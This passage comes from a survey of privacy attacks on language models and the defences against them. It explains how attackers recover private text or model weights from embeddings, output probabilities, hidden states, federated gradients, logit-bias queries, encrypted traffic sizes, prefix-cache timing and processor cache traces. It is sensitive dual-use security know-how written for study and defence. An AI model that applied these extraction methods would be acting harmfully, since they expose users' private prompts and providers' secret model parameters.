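The attack was much weaker on a model that had learned only to write the doctor's answers. The attack's average error ranged from 6 to 24 percentage points and was largest when the true share of women was 30%. Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, which this model had not learned to write, so the patients it invented were closer to those of the original model, about 63% of whom were female. An attacker with similar conversations could do better by fine-tuning shadow models on data with known shares of women and learning which words became more common as the share rose. With this method, the errors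 were between 7 and 11 points.

Estimates from the model that wrote both sides were within 0.6 points of the true share of conversations about mental disorders, 5.1%, but 4.6 points off for childbirth, where the true share was 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original model less likely to write about childbirth. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that alignment, which trains a model to respond as people prefer, protects against the same attack.

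### Attribute inference

Attribute inference often needs nothing from the training set, as when someone guesses a pregnancy from public posts. Language models can work out a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers pay too little attention to this kind of indirect inference, which is the subject of only 5.8% of the published research it surveyed.

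An attacker may also be able to infer an attribute from text that a model is processing for someone else. Some models keep a recurrent state, a set of numbers that summarises the text so far and changes with each new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests what an attacker could learn by stealing a small part of this state. The experiment used comments by 300 synthetic authors. The attacker had 8,192 numbers from the state of a Qwen model, less than 0.2% of the total, but not the comments or the authors' names.

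The attack estimated age to within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for always guessing the median age of the other authors. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for the median guess. The researchers tested the attack on authors whose data it had not trained on, so it had not just learned to recognise them. Real people's comments may give weaker or stronger clues than synthetic ones, but the result shows that an attacker can infer facts about an author from a model's intermediate numbers without reading the author's words.

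## Can a text be rebuilt from embeddings, output probabilities or gradients?

The recurrent-state attack inferred an author's age from numbers a model computed from the author's comments. Such numbers can also be enough to rebuild the text itself, sometimes word for word. An attacker might obtain a text's embedding, the probabilities a model computed after processing it, the model's internal states, or a gradient from training on it.

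### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers whether the text is a sentence or a page. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, which makes vectors useful for search. When a doctor asks the hospital's assistant a question, the software embeds the question and fetches the patient files whose vectors are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

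Many firms rent this search from an outside company. They send it only vectors and keep the documents, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues describe in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Elaasar and Lopes note in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) that such arrangements often rest on the assumption that nobody can turn a vector back into text.

An attacker cannot try every possible text, but can check any guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector. If the similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right. Vec2text, a method by Morris and colleagues, uses this comparison to improve a guess step by step. The attacker first embeds millions of public passages with the same embedding model and trains a language model to predict each passage from its vector. Embedding five million passages of 70 tokens cost about $35 at 2023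 prices. The trained model makes a rough first guess at the stolen text. The attacker embeds this guess and gives a second model the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors. The second model writes a corrected version, and the attacker repeats the embedding and correction up to 50 times.

For one Wikipedia sentence, the first guess named the right artist, Nabo Gass, but gave the wrong birth date and birthplace. By the fourth round, the guess matched the sentence exactly. After 50 rounds, one version of the method recovered 52.0% of 32-token passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that never embedded its own guesses.

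A wider search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round, gave the best results. In the table, token overlap (F1) combines the share of the original's tokens found in the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction's tokens found in the original.

| Embedding model and text | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open), Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99% |
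| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84% |

The overlap fell to about 52% on news articles, which differed from the training passages and were cut to 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts, although firms commonly embed them.

An inexact reconstruction can still identify someone. The researchers also attacked the embeddings of hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. Another group had replaced the names of patients and staff in these notes with invented ones. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

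Elaasar and Lopes trained the same kind of attack on newer commercial models. Training took about 60 hours on five graphics processors for text-embedding-3-small. Ignoring capitalisation, the attack recovered 47.4% of health questions of 60 to 80 characters from that model's vectors and 31.6% from those of Mistral's mistral-embed. People had typed these questions to a chatbot, many with stock openings, so they were not medical records. The attack recovered only 14.8% from GTR-base, compared with the 92% that vec2text had reached on Wikipedia passages. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time, so neither their figures nor vec2text's are fixed properties of an embedding model.

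Newer methods need less access. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, in which the attacker trains a text generator on public data with their own embedding model, then uses a few leaked vectors and some queries to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to their own. It also describes Zero2Text, which skips the advance training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them through the victim's embedding service and updates the map as the results come back. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, covers an attack that works without queries by using a few leaked documents and their vectors to build an imitation of the embedding model. None of these methods would help an attacker who had only the vectors from a private embedding model.

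The database company holds the vectors, and anyone who breaks into it or steals a backup gets them too. Most firms use one of a few commercial embedding models, so an attacker can usually query the model that produced the vectors.

Adding random noise to each vector before storing it offers some protection. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the overlap in word sequences between the reconstructed and original texts to 13% of its former level. But the attack had been trained on vectors without noise, and an attacker who expected noise might do better. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an existing inversion method recovered no meaningful wording from a system that merged every four tokens into one vector and then added noise.

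### Output probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prompt. "Results" may be the most likely token after "The clinic rang about my test" whether the previous sentence was about a dog or a diabetic child, but the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens will differ slightly. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Model Inversion* by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Far beyond the changed word, the most likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but the full list of probabilities still differed in many low-order digits.

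They then trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from such a list, using 2.33 million prompts and the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B computed after each. The model recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2.

Commercial services rarely return the full list of token probabilities, but some offer a setting called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker can raise one token's bias until the model picks that token. The smallest bias that works shows how much less likely the token originally was than the model's first choice. Repeating this for all 100,277 tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary would take a huge number of queries.

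*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of probabilities an attacker must collect. A model computes its list of probabilities from one internal vector, which is much shorter than the list. An attacker who knows slightly more probabilities than the vector has entries can therefore work out the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 values per step. Needing fewer values made it practical to collect probabilities from up to 64 steps of the answer, which helps because a chat model often paraphrases parts of the prompt as it answers. The attack recovered 51% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly, and 60% of prompts that asked for code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

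System prompts were much harder to recover. Without further training, the attack reached a token overlap of 38% on one collection of system prompts and 34% on another. An attack trained on one model also worked poorly on others. On Llama 3 Instruct, the attack recovered 33% of ordinary prompts, compared with 45% on Llama 2 Chat under the same settings. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training caused the difference.

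Text answers contain much less information, because many prompts can lead to the same answer. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to write backwards from an answer to its prompt. They had the target model generate text from every token in its vocabulary, trained on that text in reverse, and finished with 400 real prompts and answers. Given one answer per prompt, the method exactly recovered 65% of 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, compared with 25% for the best earlier text-only method they tested. Exact recovery fell to 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat and was also much lower for GPT-4o. The recovered prompts often had a similar meaning to the originals, but a similar prompt may be missing the name or number that made the original private.

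People who query an ordinary service know their own prompts, so attackers there usually target the hidden system prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) identifies a threat to users' prompts too. Some systems split a model across several computers, and the owner of the last one sees the output computed from other people's prompts. Anyone can attempt the text-only attack on an answer a user has published. Timing and encrypted traffic can also reveal parts of a prompt to people who never see the output.

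### Internal states

Each layer of the model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token of the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, the probability of different prompts ending in the same state is zero. Researchers had often assumed this could happen because several of the model's operations lose information when taken alone. For example, one rescales vectors, so two that differ only in scale become identical.

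Their theorem covers models that read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The model's operations must be real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness), as most common ones are. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different states at their last token.

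The proof takes two prompts, *s* and *s′*, and measures the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(*s*; θ) − r(*s′*; θ)‖²

A function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it, just as a random point in a square has no chance of falling exactly on a given line. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which the two states differ. It also shows that a training step can bend and stretch the space of weights but cannot flatten a region of it onto such a thin set. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

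The theorem does not account for the rounding that real computers do, and a developer could force a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The researchers therefore compared the last states of 100,000 prompts in each of several models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits caused none either.

The recovery algorithm SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden states of every token at one layer. The first token's state depends only on that token, so the attacker tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces a matching state. The attacker then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens already recovered. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in about 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order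 took more than an hour.

The theorem does not make prompts recoverable from a chatbot's answers, because thousands of questions have the answer "Yes" and the software discards the states and probabilities that distinguished them. SIPIT needs more than the exact last state, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from that state alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the full list of output probabilities, again with a caveat about rounding, but a service that returns five log-probabilities reveals only a small part of that list.

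The states are sensitive, however. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company storing them should have the same legal duties as one storing the prompts. They distinguish their position from the 2024 view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data, because that view concerned training data, not the prompts a model is processing.

The most direct application is to split inference, in which a phone runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server that runs the rest, partly to keep the user's words off the server. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, show how a server that knows all the weights can recover those words. The server starts with random vectors in place of the prompt's tokens and adjusts them until the phone's layers would produce the states it received, then replaces each vector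 with the nearest real token. On patients' questions averaging 112 tokens, the attack recovered an average of more than 98% of the tokens for each of six Qwen3 models. The lowest average for any model was 92%, for Falcon3-1B.

In split inference, the server's operator therefore has everything the attack needs. Someone who obtains a leaked cache of intermediate results or controls one of the computers in a shared pipeline could also carry out the attack. Ordinary customers do not normally receive hidden states.

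### Gradients

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their letters. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own letters and sends only that to a coordinating server, which combines the gradients and updates the shared model. Gradient inversion recovers the letters from the individual hospitals' gradients.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that can do this exactly. The gradient for one weight matrix in the model's first layer is a product:

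∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Here L is the loss, each row of Z is the vector of one token in the batch, and Q = ZW is the layer's output. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of these token vectors.

Suppose each vector had three entries and the batch had two tokens. All the weighted sums would lie on the plane containing those two vectors, and the vector of a token that was not in the batch would almost certainly lie off it. The attacker can test every token in the vocabulary this way. With three tokens, the sums would usually fill the whole space, so every token would pass and the test would reveal nothing.

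The attacker orders the tokens using the second layer, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. The attacker extends each partial sentence by one candidate token at a time and keeps the extensions that pass the same test at this layer.

The attack works only if the total number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the length of the model's vectors. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 entries, so the limit is just under 24 sentences of 32 tokens, and a single 800-token document would exceed it. Llama 2 7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, which raises the limit to nearly 128 such sentences, so larger models are easier to attack. On GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, the attack reconstructed batches of up to 128 texts with near-perfect word overlap.

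Larger batches make recovery harder but not impossible. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) found that its attack recovered less as batches grew, and that DAGER's performance dropped because there were more combinations to search and repeated tokens were hard to place. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that DAGER also weakened with batch size on BERT but stayed strong on GPT-2. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes subtracting the contribution of sentences already recovered from the summed gradient to expose others that the sum had hidden. Fine-tuning only LoRA's small set of added weights does not remove the risk. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers the average vector of the words at each position from the LoRA gradient, then looks for the vocabulary words closest to that average.

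The coordinating server usually has the necessary access, since it receives the updates and knows the model. It can run DAGER while following the agreed procedure, so the hospitals would notice nothing. A dishonest server could also plant weights designed to capture the data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* shows that another participant may be able to attack too. If a hospital uploads its letters to a commercial fine-tuning service, the provider already has the text, so no reconstruction is needed.

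### The model's own weights

The method that made prompt recovery more efficient relies on the fact that a model computes its list of probabilities from a much shorter internal vector. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same fact to recover part of a model. The final layer multiplies the internal vector, which has *h* entries, by a matrix W to give a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores to probabilities. In typical models, *h* is a few thousand and *l* is 32,000 or more.

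Suppose *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens. Each prompt would produce five scores, always a mixture of the same two columns of W. After two different prompts, the scores for any third would be a weighted sum of the first two sets, so an attacker who kept sending prompts would find only two independent sets and know that *h* was 2. For a real model, the attacker sends slightly more than *h* random prompts, stacks the scores in a table and counts the independent rows. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the true value of *h*.

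Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the same table into factors, one of which equals the final layer W multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker therefore gets the layer in different coordinates, and no number of queries of this kind can fully determine the original ones.

OpenAI's service returned only the five highest log-probabilities, so the researchers used logit bias to bring four chosen tokens at a time into the top five. They compared each with a fixed reference token, subtracted the bias, and moved on to the next four. They tested five models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found.

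| OpenAI model | Entries in the internal vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

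The attack exposes one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the others. It does not reveal prompts or training data, and they found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. It harms the provider by revealing the model's size, which the provider had kept secret. Any paying customer with access to these settings could have carried out the attack.

After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both changed their services to make it impossible or more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities would not stop it, because an attacker can still find the scores, at about ten times the cost, by adjusting the logit bias and watching which token the model picks. Removing logit bias would block the attack, but developers use it to keep a model's output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues also suggest forbidding customers to use logit bias and log-probabilities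 in the same query, or replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. By mid-2025, according to Nazir and colleagues, some services had deprecated logit bias, but it had not disappeared.

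## What do timing, message sizes and shared caches reveal?

Attacks on embeddings, probabilities and gradients need values that a model computed from the hidden text. An eavesdropper on a wireless network or another customer of the same server lacks these values and has to work from message sizes and the time a reply takes to begin.

### Why encryption hides words but not their lengths

Most services stream a model's answer, which means that they send each token, or a few tokens together, as soon as the model produces them. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, makes the contents unreadable. But modern TLS ciphers preserve the length of each message, apart from a constant C:

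size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that each message from DeepSeek's web chatbot contained 102 bytes of fixed wrapping. A message of 107 bytes therefore carries a token of five English letters. DeepSeek's model splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so an observer can infer the lengths 5 and 7. GPT models split it into three tokens, with lengths 2, 3 and 7.

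In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky trained language models to reconstruct a chatbot's answers from these token lengths. Many sentences fit a sequence such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6, but far fewer sound like a chatbot's answer. Because the first sentence often reveals the topic, they used one model to reconstruct it and another to reconstruct the rest from the lengths and the text recovered so far. Cloudflare, which hosts AI services, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each message.

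Timing also reveals information about the generated text. Some servers use speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them in one step, so predictable passages arrive in bigger bursts than surprising ones.

### Detecting a topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could identify conversations on one sensitive topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, leaving 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data so that the classifiers could not succeed by recognising a familiar question.

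Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the true-positive rate. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or put guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored 98% or more for 13 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes were usually more informative than timing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the best score was 98.6% from sizes alone and 76.7% from timing alone.

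An agency that searched all of an internet provider's traffic would face much worse odds, because very few conversations would concern its topic. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations on 17 of the models without a false alarm. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, and it is fragile. Their other precision figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, a single false alarm in that set would correspond to about four for each target conversation and lower the precision from 100% to about 4.5%. An observer who watches only one suspect's traffic can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate.

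McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences, while some others had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each message. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not a practical one for now. Their earlier figures support this for mass surveillance, since an attack that scored 93.4% had a precision of only 1.5% at the same odds and recall.

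They also simulated two other defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it benefited less than most models. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injecting fake messages at random intervals lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping makes the answer appear in bursts, and the fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

### Guessing the whole conversation

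Zhang and colleagues compared seven common ways of delivering a model's answers. The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had the strongest protection because they grouped tokens and padded messages, so an observer saw only blocks of several thousand bytes. The other six arrangements leaked information. For example, a company that builds its own chatbot on GPT-4o receives grouped tokens from OpenAI but often passes them on to its users one at a time, which removes the protection.

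For each of the six, the researchers trained a classifier to sort conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table shows four of the six. An API is the interface through which other programs use a model. The results in the last column are based only on the number of tokens that arrive together, which padding does not hide.

| Service | Topic | Accuracy with message lengths | Accuracy without them |
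|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web chatbot | Medical | 98.2% | 73.3% |
| | Legal | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | Medical | 93.7% | 72.6% |
| | Legal | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o's API | Medical | 73.0% | 11.0% |
| | Legal | 80.7% | 10.1% |
| Another firm's chatbot, built on a GPT model | Medical | 92.0% | 11.2% |
| | Legal | 89.2% | 10.5% |

Padding would leave the classifier doing little better than guessing on the GPT services. Even with padding, an observer could still name the right topic for more than half of the conversations on DeepSeek's services, which produce several tokens in one step. In most tests, fake messages barely lowered the classifier's accuracy until they made up a large share of the traffic. Adding one fake message for every real one cut the accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

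Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the text. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and stores each conversation with its traffic pattern. After the attacker observes the victim's traffic, a program finds the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model on the attacker's computer uses them as examples to write a likely answer, restricted to tokens that fit the observed lengths. A second model guesses which prompt could have led to that answer. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times. Recovering 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in queries and took about 150 hours on graphics processors.

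The reported success rate averaged 95%, but an attack counted as successful if the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original. In the medical tests, the prompts came from a fixed questionnaire. The stored prompts that the program retrieved already had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's. The full attack's average was between 0.94 and 0.96, and a reconstruction with that score can still list the wrong symptom.

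The legal tests are better evidence of recovery. On a character-by-character measure where 1 means identical, the retrieved answers scored 0.42 on average. The recovered answers scored 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot but only 0.49 for GPT-4o's API. Prompts were harder to recover than answers because the traffic reflects them only indirectly. The recovered legal prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.58 with the originals, compared with 0.47 for the retrieved prompts.

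### Why a cached prompt gets a faster reply

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer. For each token in the prompt, it computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens produce the same keys and values for those tokens. A prefix cache stores these keys and values, so the server only has to compute them for the rest of the second prompt.

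Reusing cached tokens shortens the time to first token. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this for a model with 7 billion weights on one graphics processor. When a prompt shared 2,119 tokens with an earlier one, the first token took 32.8 milliseconds if those tokens were in the cache and 149.6 if they were not. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 38.7 and 104.1 milliseconds.

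Several conditions can hide this gap. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap grew with the size of the model and the length of the shared beginning, and was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion weights. It also shrank on a faster graphics processor and almost disappeared on a busy server, where requests spent most of their time waiting in a queue.

### Testing guesses about another user's prompt

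Suppose the hospital's assistant puts the same instructions before every question, and an attacker on the same server knows them. The attacker sends the instructions followed by a guess at how a doctor's question begins. An unusually fast reply suggests that the guess is right. The attacker's guess is then in the cache, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating it until unrelated requests have flushed it out.

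The difficulty of recovering a prompt from cache timing depends on how the server compares prompts. Suppose 16 tokens are unknown and the vocabulary has only ten tokens. If the cache matches token by token, the attacker needs at most ten guesses for each token, or 160 in all. If the cache matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens, a guess with 15 correct tokens is as slow as one with none, so the attacker has to find the right block among 10¹⁶ possibilities. With a realistic vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the token-by-token search takes at most about 2.4 million guesses, while the block search has about 10⁸³ possibilities. An attacker can use a language model to try likely guesses first, but the block search remains infeasible for ordinary prose.

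Attacks published in 2024 recovered prompts token by token from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. According to Addagada, vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts one-token cache blocks and uses 16-token blocks by default. This prevents token-by-token recovery of free text on current vLLM. SGLang's cache finds the longest match without rounding to such blocks, so a partly correct guess can still produce a faster reply.

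Blocks give much less protection when the attacker knows most of the prompt. Suppose a bank's application always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number and a month. There are 10⁸ possible account numbers, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. The attacker can check whether someone recently looked up a particular account with a single request, whatever the block size. In the hospital, a member of staff could test whether a colleague had asked about a certain patient, which may be all they want to know.

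In *Mirage* (2026), Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks against SGLang without a defence. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with up to 10,000 guesses. In the third attack, the attacker sends a batch of guesses together and identifies the best one from the order of the replies, not the size of the delay. This works because SGLang serves the request with the longest cached match first.

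| Model | First token of a private detail, from 467 candidates | Patient's name and condition, from lists of 500 each | Sensitive token, from the order of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion weights | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The first two attacks weaken sharply as the models get smaller, as expected from Pennas and colleagues' measurements. The third works on all three models, so a server can still be vulnerable when the timing gap is small.

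### Who shares a cache with whom

All these attacks require the attacker and the victim to share a cache. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organisation, Anthropic for each workspace within an organisation, Google for each project, and Microsoft for each subscription. A stranger with an account at the same provider should therefore be unable to test guesses. But if all the hospital's staff use the assistant through one account, this separation does not protect a doctor from a colleague.

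Gateway services can undo the separation between customers. One such service, OpenRouter, gives customers access to many providers' models through one account. By default it forwards their requests under its own credentials, so each provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this arrangement with three providers in November and December 2025. One account sent random prompts of 4,096 tokens, and a second account then sent prompts with the same first 95% of tokens.

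Fahey found no cache sharing between customers with direct accounts at Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. He did find some at each provider when requests went through OpenRouter's default setting. Groq reported cached tokens for the second account in every test, while OpenAI did so in only 4.8% of tests. Fireworks replied in 386 milliseconds on average when the first account had sent a matching prompt, compared with 428 otherwise. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials through OpenRouter.

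Fahey did not reconstruct anyone's prompt, and in his tests the second account already knew 3,891 of the 4,096 tokens. Timing was also unreliable over the internet, and did not reveal OpenAI's caching even within one account. However, OpenAI and Groq state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker does not need timing. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report.

### What it costs to close the cache channel

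Servers can give each customer a separate cache. One way is to mix a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the label of each cached block, so that one customer's prompts never match another's entries. vLLM supports salting, but it is off by default. In Addagada's tests, computing a salted label took less than two microseconds per request.

The larger drawback is that the server has to process the same instructions again for every customer. Yan and Zhang found that separate caches and salts both raised the median time to first token by about 45% for the 14-billion-weight model at moderate load. For their smallest model, the delay grew several-fold at higher loads. A server running Llama 3 with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests a second, while one with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many.

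Addagada suggests adding the salt only from the point where the private part of a prompt begins, so that customers can still share the cached common instructions. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, he estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by caching. He has not measured the saving, and vLLM has no setting for salting only part of a prompt.

CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, lets customers share cached text until a second customer reuses a passage, then stops other customers from reusing whatever the first customer wrote after that passage. In their tests, performance was within 5–10% of a fully shared cache, and latency was up to 30% lower than with separate caches. About 4% of prompts containing private details remained exposed. In these, the private detail was in the first block, or the attacker could guess it on the first try before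 anyone else had reused the passage.

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's system, keeps the cache shared but delays some replies. It counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive passage. The first gets a normal reply. If the user quickly tries a second, Mirage delays the whole stream of tokens until it would have started without a cache. This cut the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. Ordinary requests for public text slowed by no more than 1.5%, because the delay happens after the graphics processor has finished. Under attack, a reply took about 418 milliseconds to begin instead of 150.

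Yan and Zhang reason that one free guess cannot uncover a secret with many possible values. But in Addagada's example, one guess is enough to confirm a suspicion, and several people with separate accounts could each use one. An operator can reduce the allowance to zero, but then every request for a sensitive passage, including a doctor's first, takes about 417 milliseconds to begin.

Salting does not protect a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them when a new question has a similar embedding. A reused answer arrives in milliseconds, so the difference in response time between a reused answer and a new one is much larger than with a prefix cache. In Yan and Zhang's tests on an unprotected semantic cache, an attacker could tell, at least 96% of the time, which of ten medical topics somebody had asked about. A version of Mirage that counts how many different topics a user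 tries reduced this to between 4% and 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The alternative is to give each customer a separate cache.

### Models on a personal computer

Running a model locally keeps its answers off the network, but other programs on the same computer may still be able to infer them. A model outputs each token as a number, and the processor looks up the matching text in a table. These lookups leave traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) shows how another program can reconstruct answers from these traces.

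The spying program needs no administrator rights, but it has to run on the same physical core as the model's software. Many processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs use one core at the same time. The attack has four steps:

1. The program detects that a lookup is about to happen. The code for the lookup sits in memory that all programs share, so the spy removes it from the cache and repeatedly times how long it takes to load. A fast load means that the model's software has just used it.
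2. The program fills all 64 sections (sets) of the core's innermost data cache with its own data. After the lookup, it times how long it takes to read that data back. A slow section suggests that the lookup used it.
3. The program groups similar traces and replaces each one with one of 64 symbols.
4. A language model translates the sequence of symbols into text.

A single trace cannot identify a token, because many tokens share each section. If each table entry takes up 32 bytes, the entry for token 100 starts at byte 3,200, which falls in section 50 because each section holds 64 bytes. The pattern repeats every 4,096 bytes, so token 228, which starts at byte 7,296, also falls in section 50. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an average of 500 share each section. A classifier trying to identify the token from one trace was right less than 1% of the time. A sequence of traces reveals much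 more, because only some combinations of the possible tokens form sensible sentences.

The attacker first has to learn which traces go with which tokens, by sending prompts to the local model and recording the cache while it answers. This took 250 queries designed for the purpose, or about 7,650 ordinary ones. Another language model judged whether each reconstructed answer meant the same as the original. It accepted about 56% to 87% of general chatbot answers, depending on the computer, the model and the software, and about 78% to 93% of answers to medical questions.

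Weiss and colleagues recorded the traces for these measurements by running the lookup repeatedly for each token, so the traces may be cleaner than those from a live conversation. They also demonstrated the attack on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines. The attack matters most when the spying program cannot read the user's files directly, for example because the operating system restricts it or several people share the computer.

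Turning off simultaneous multithreading would prevent the attacker from running on the same core, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25–35%. Restarting the model's software may also help with some programs. For example, a common Hugging Face library can arrange its table differently each time it starts, which would force the attacker to learn the traces again. But many local models run for long periods without a restart.

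## How is private data drawn from retrieval stores, system prompts and memory?

A user may get hidden text by asking the model for it, provided that the text is in the prompt, whereas someone who watches traffic or times a shared cache has to infer the text from its traces. A model can usually copy text it has just read, as Cooper and colleagues found when they asked OLMo 2 to repeat Wikipedia passages, but it can reveal training text only if it memorised it. Much of the private text in a prompt comes from the system prompt, the retrieval store or the assistant's memory rather than the user.

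### The path of a question

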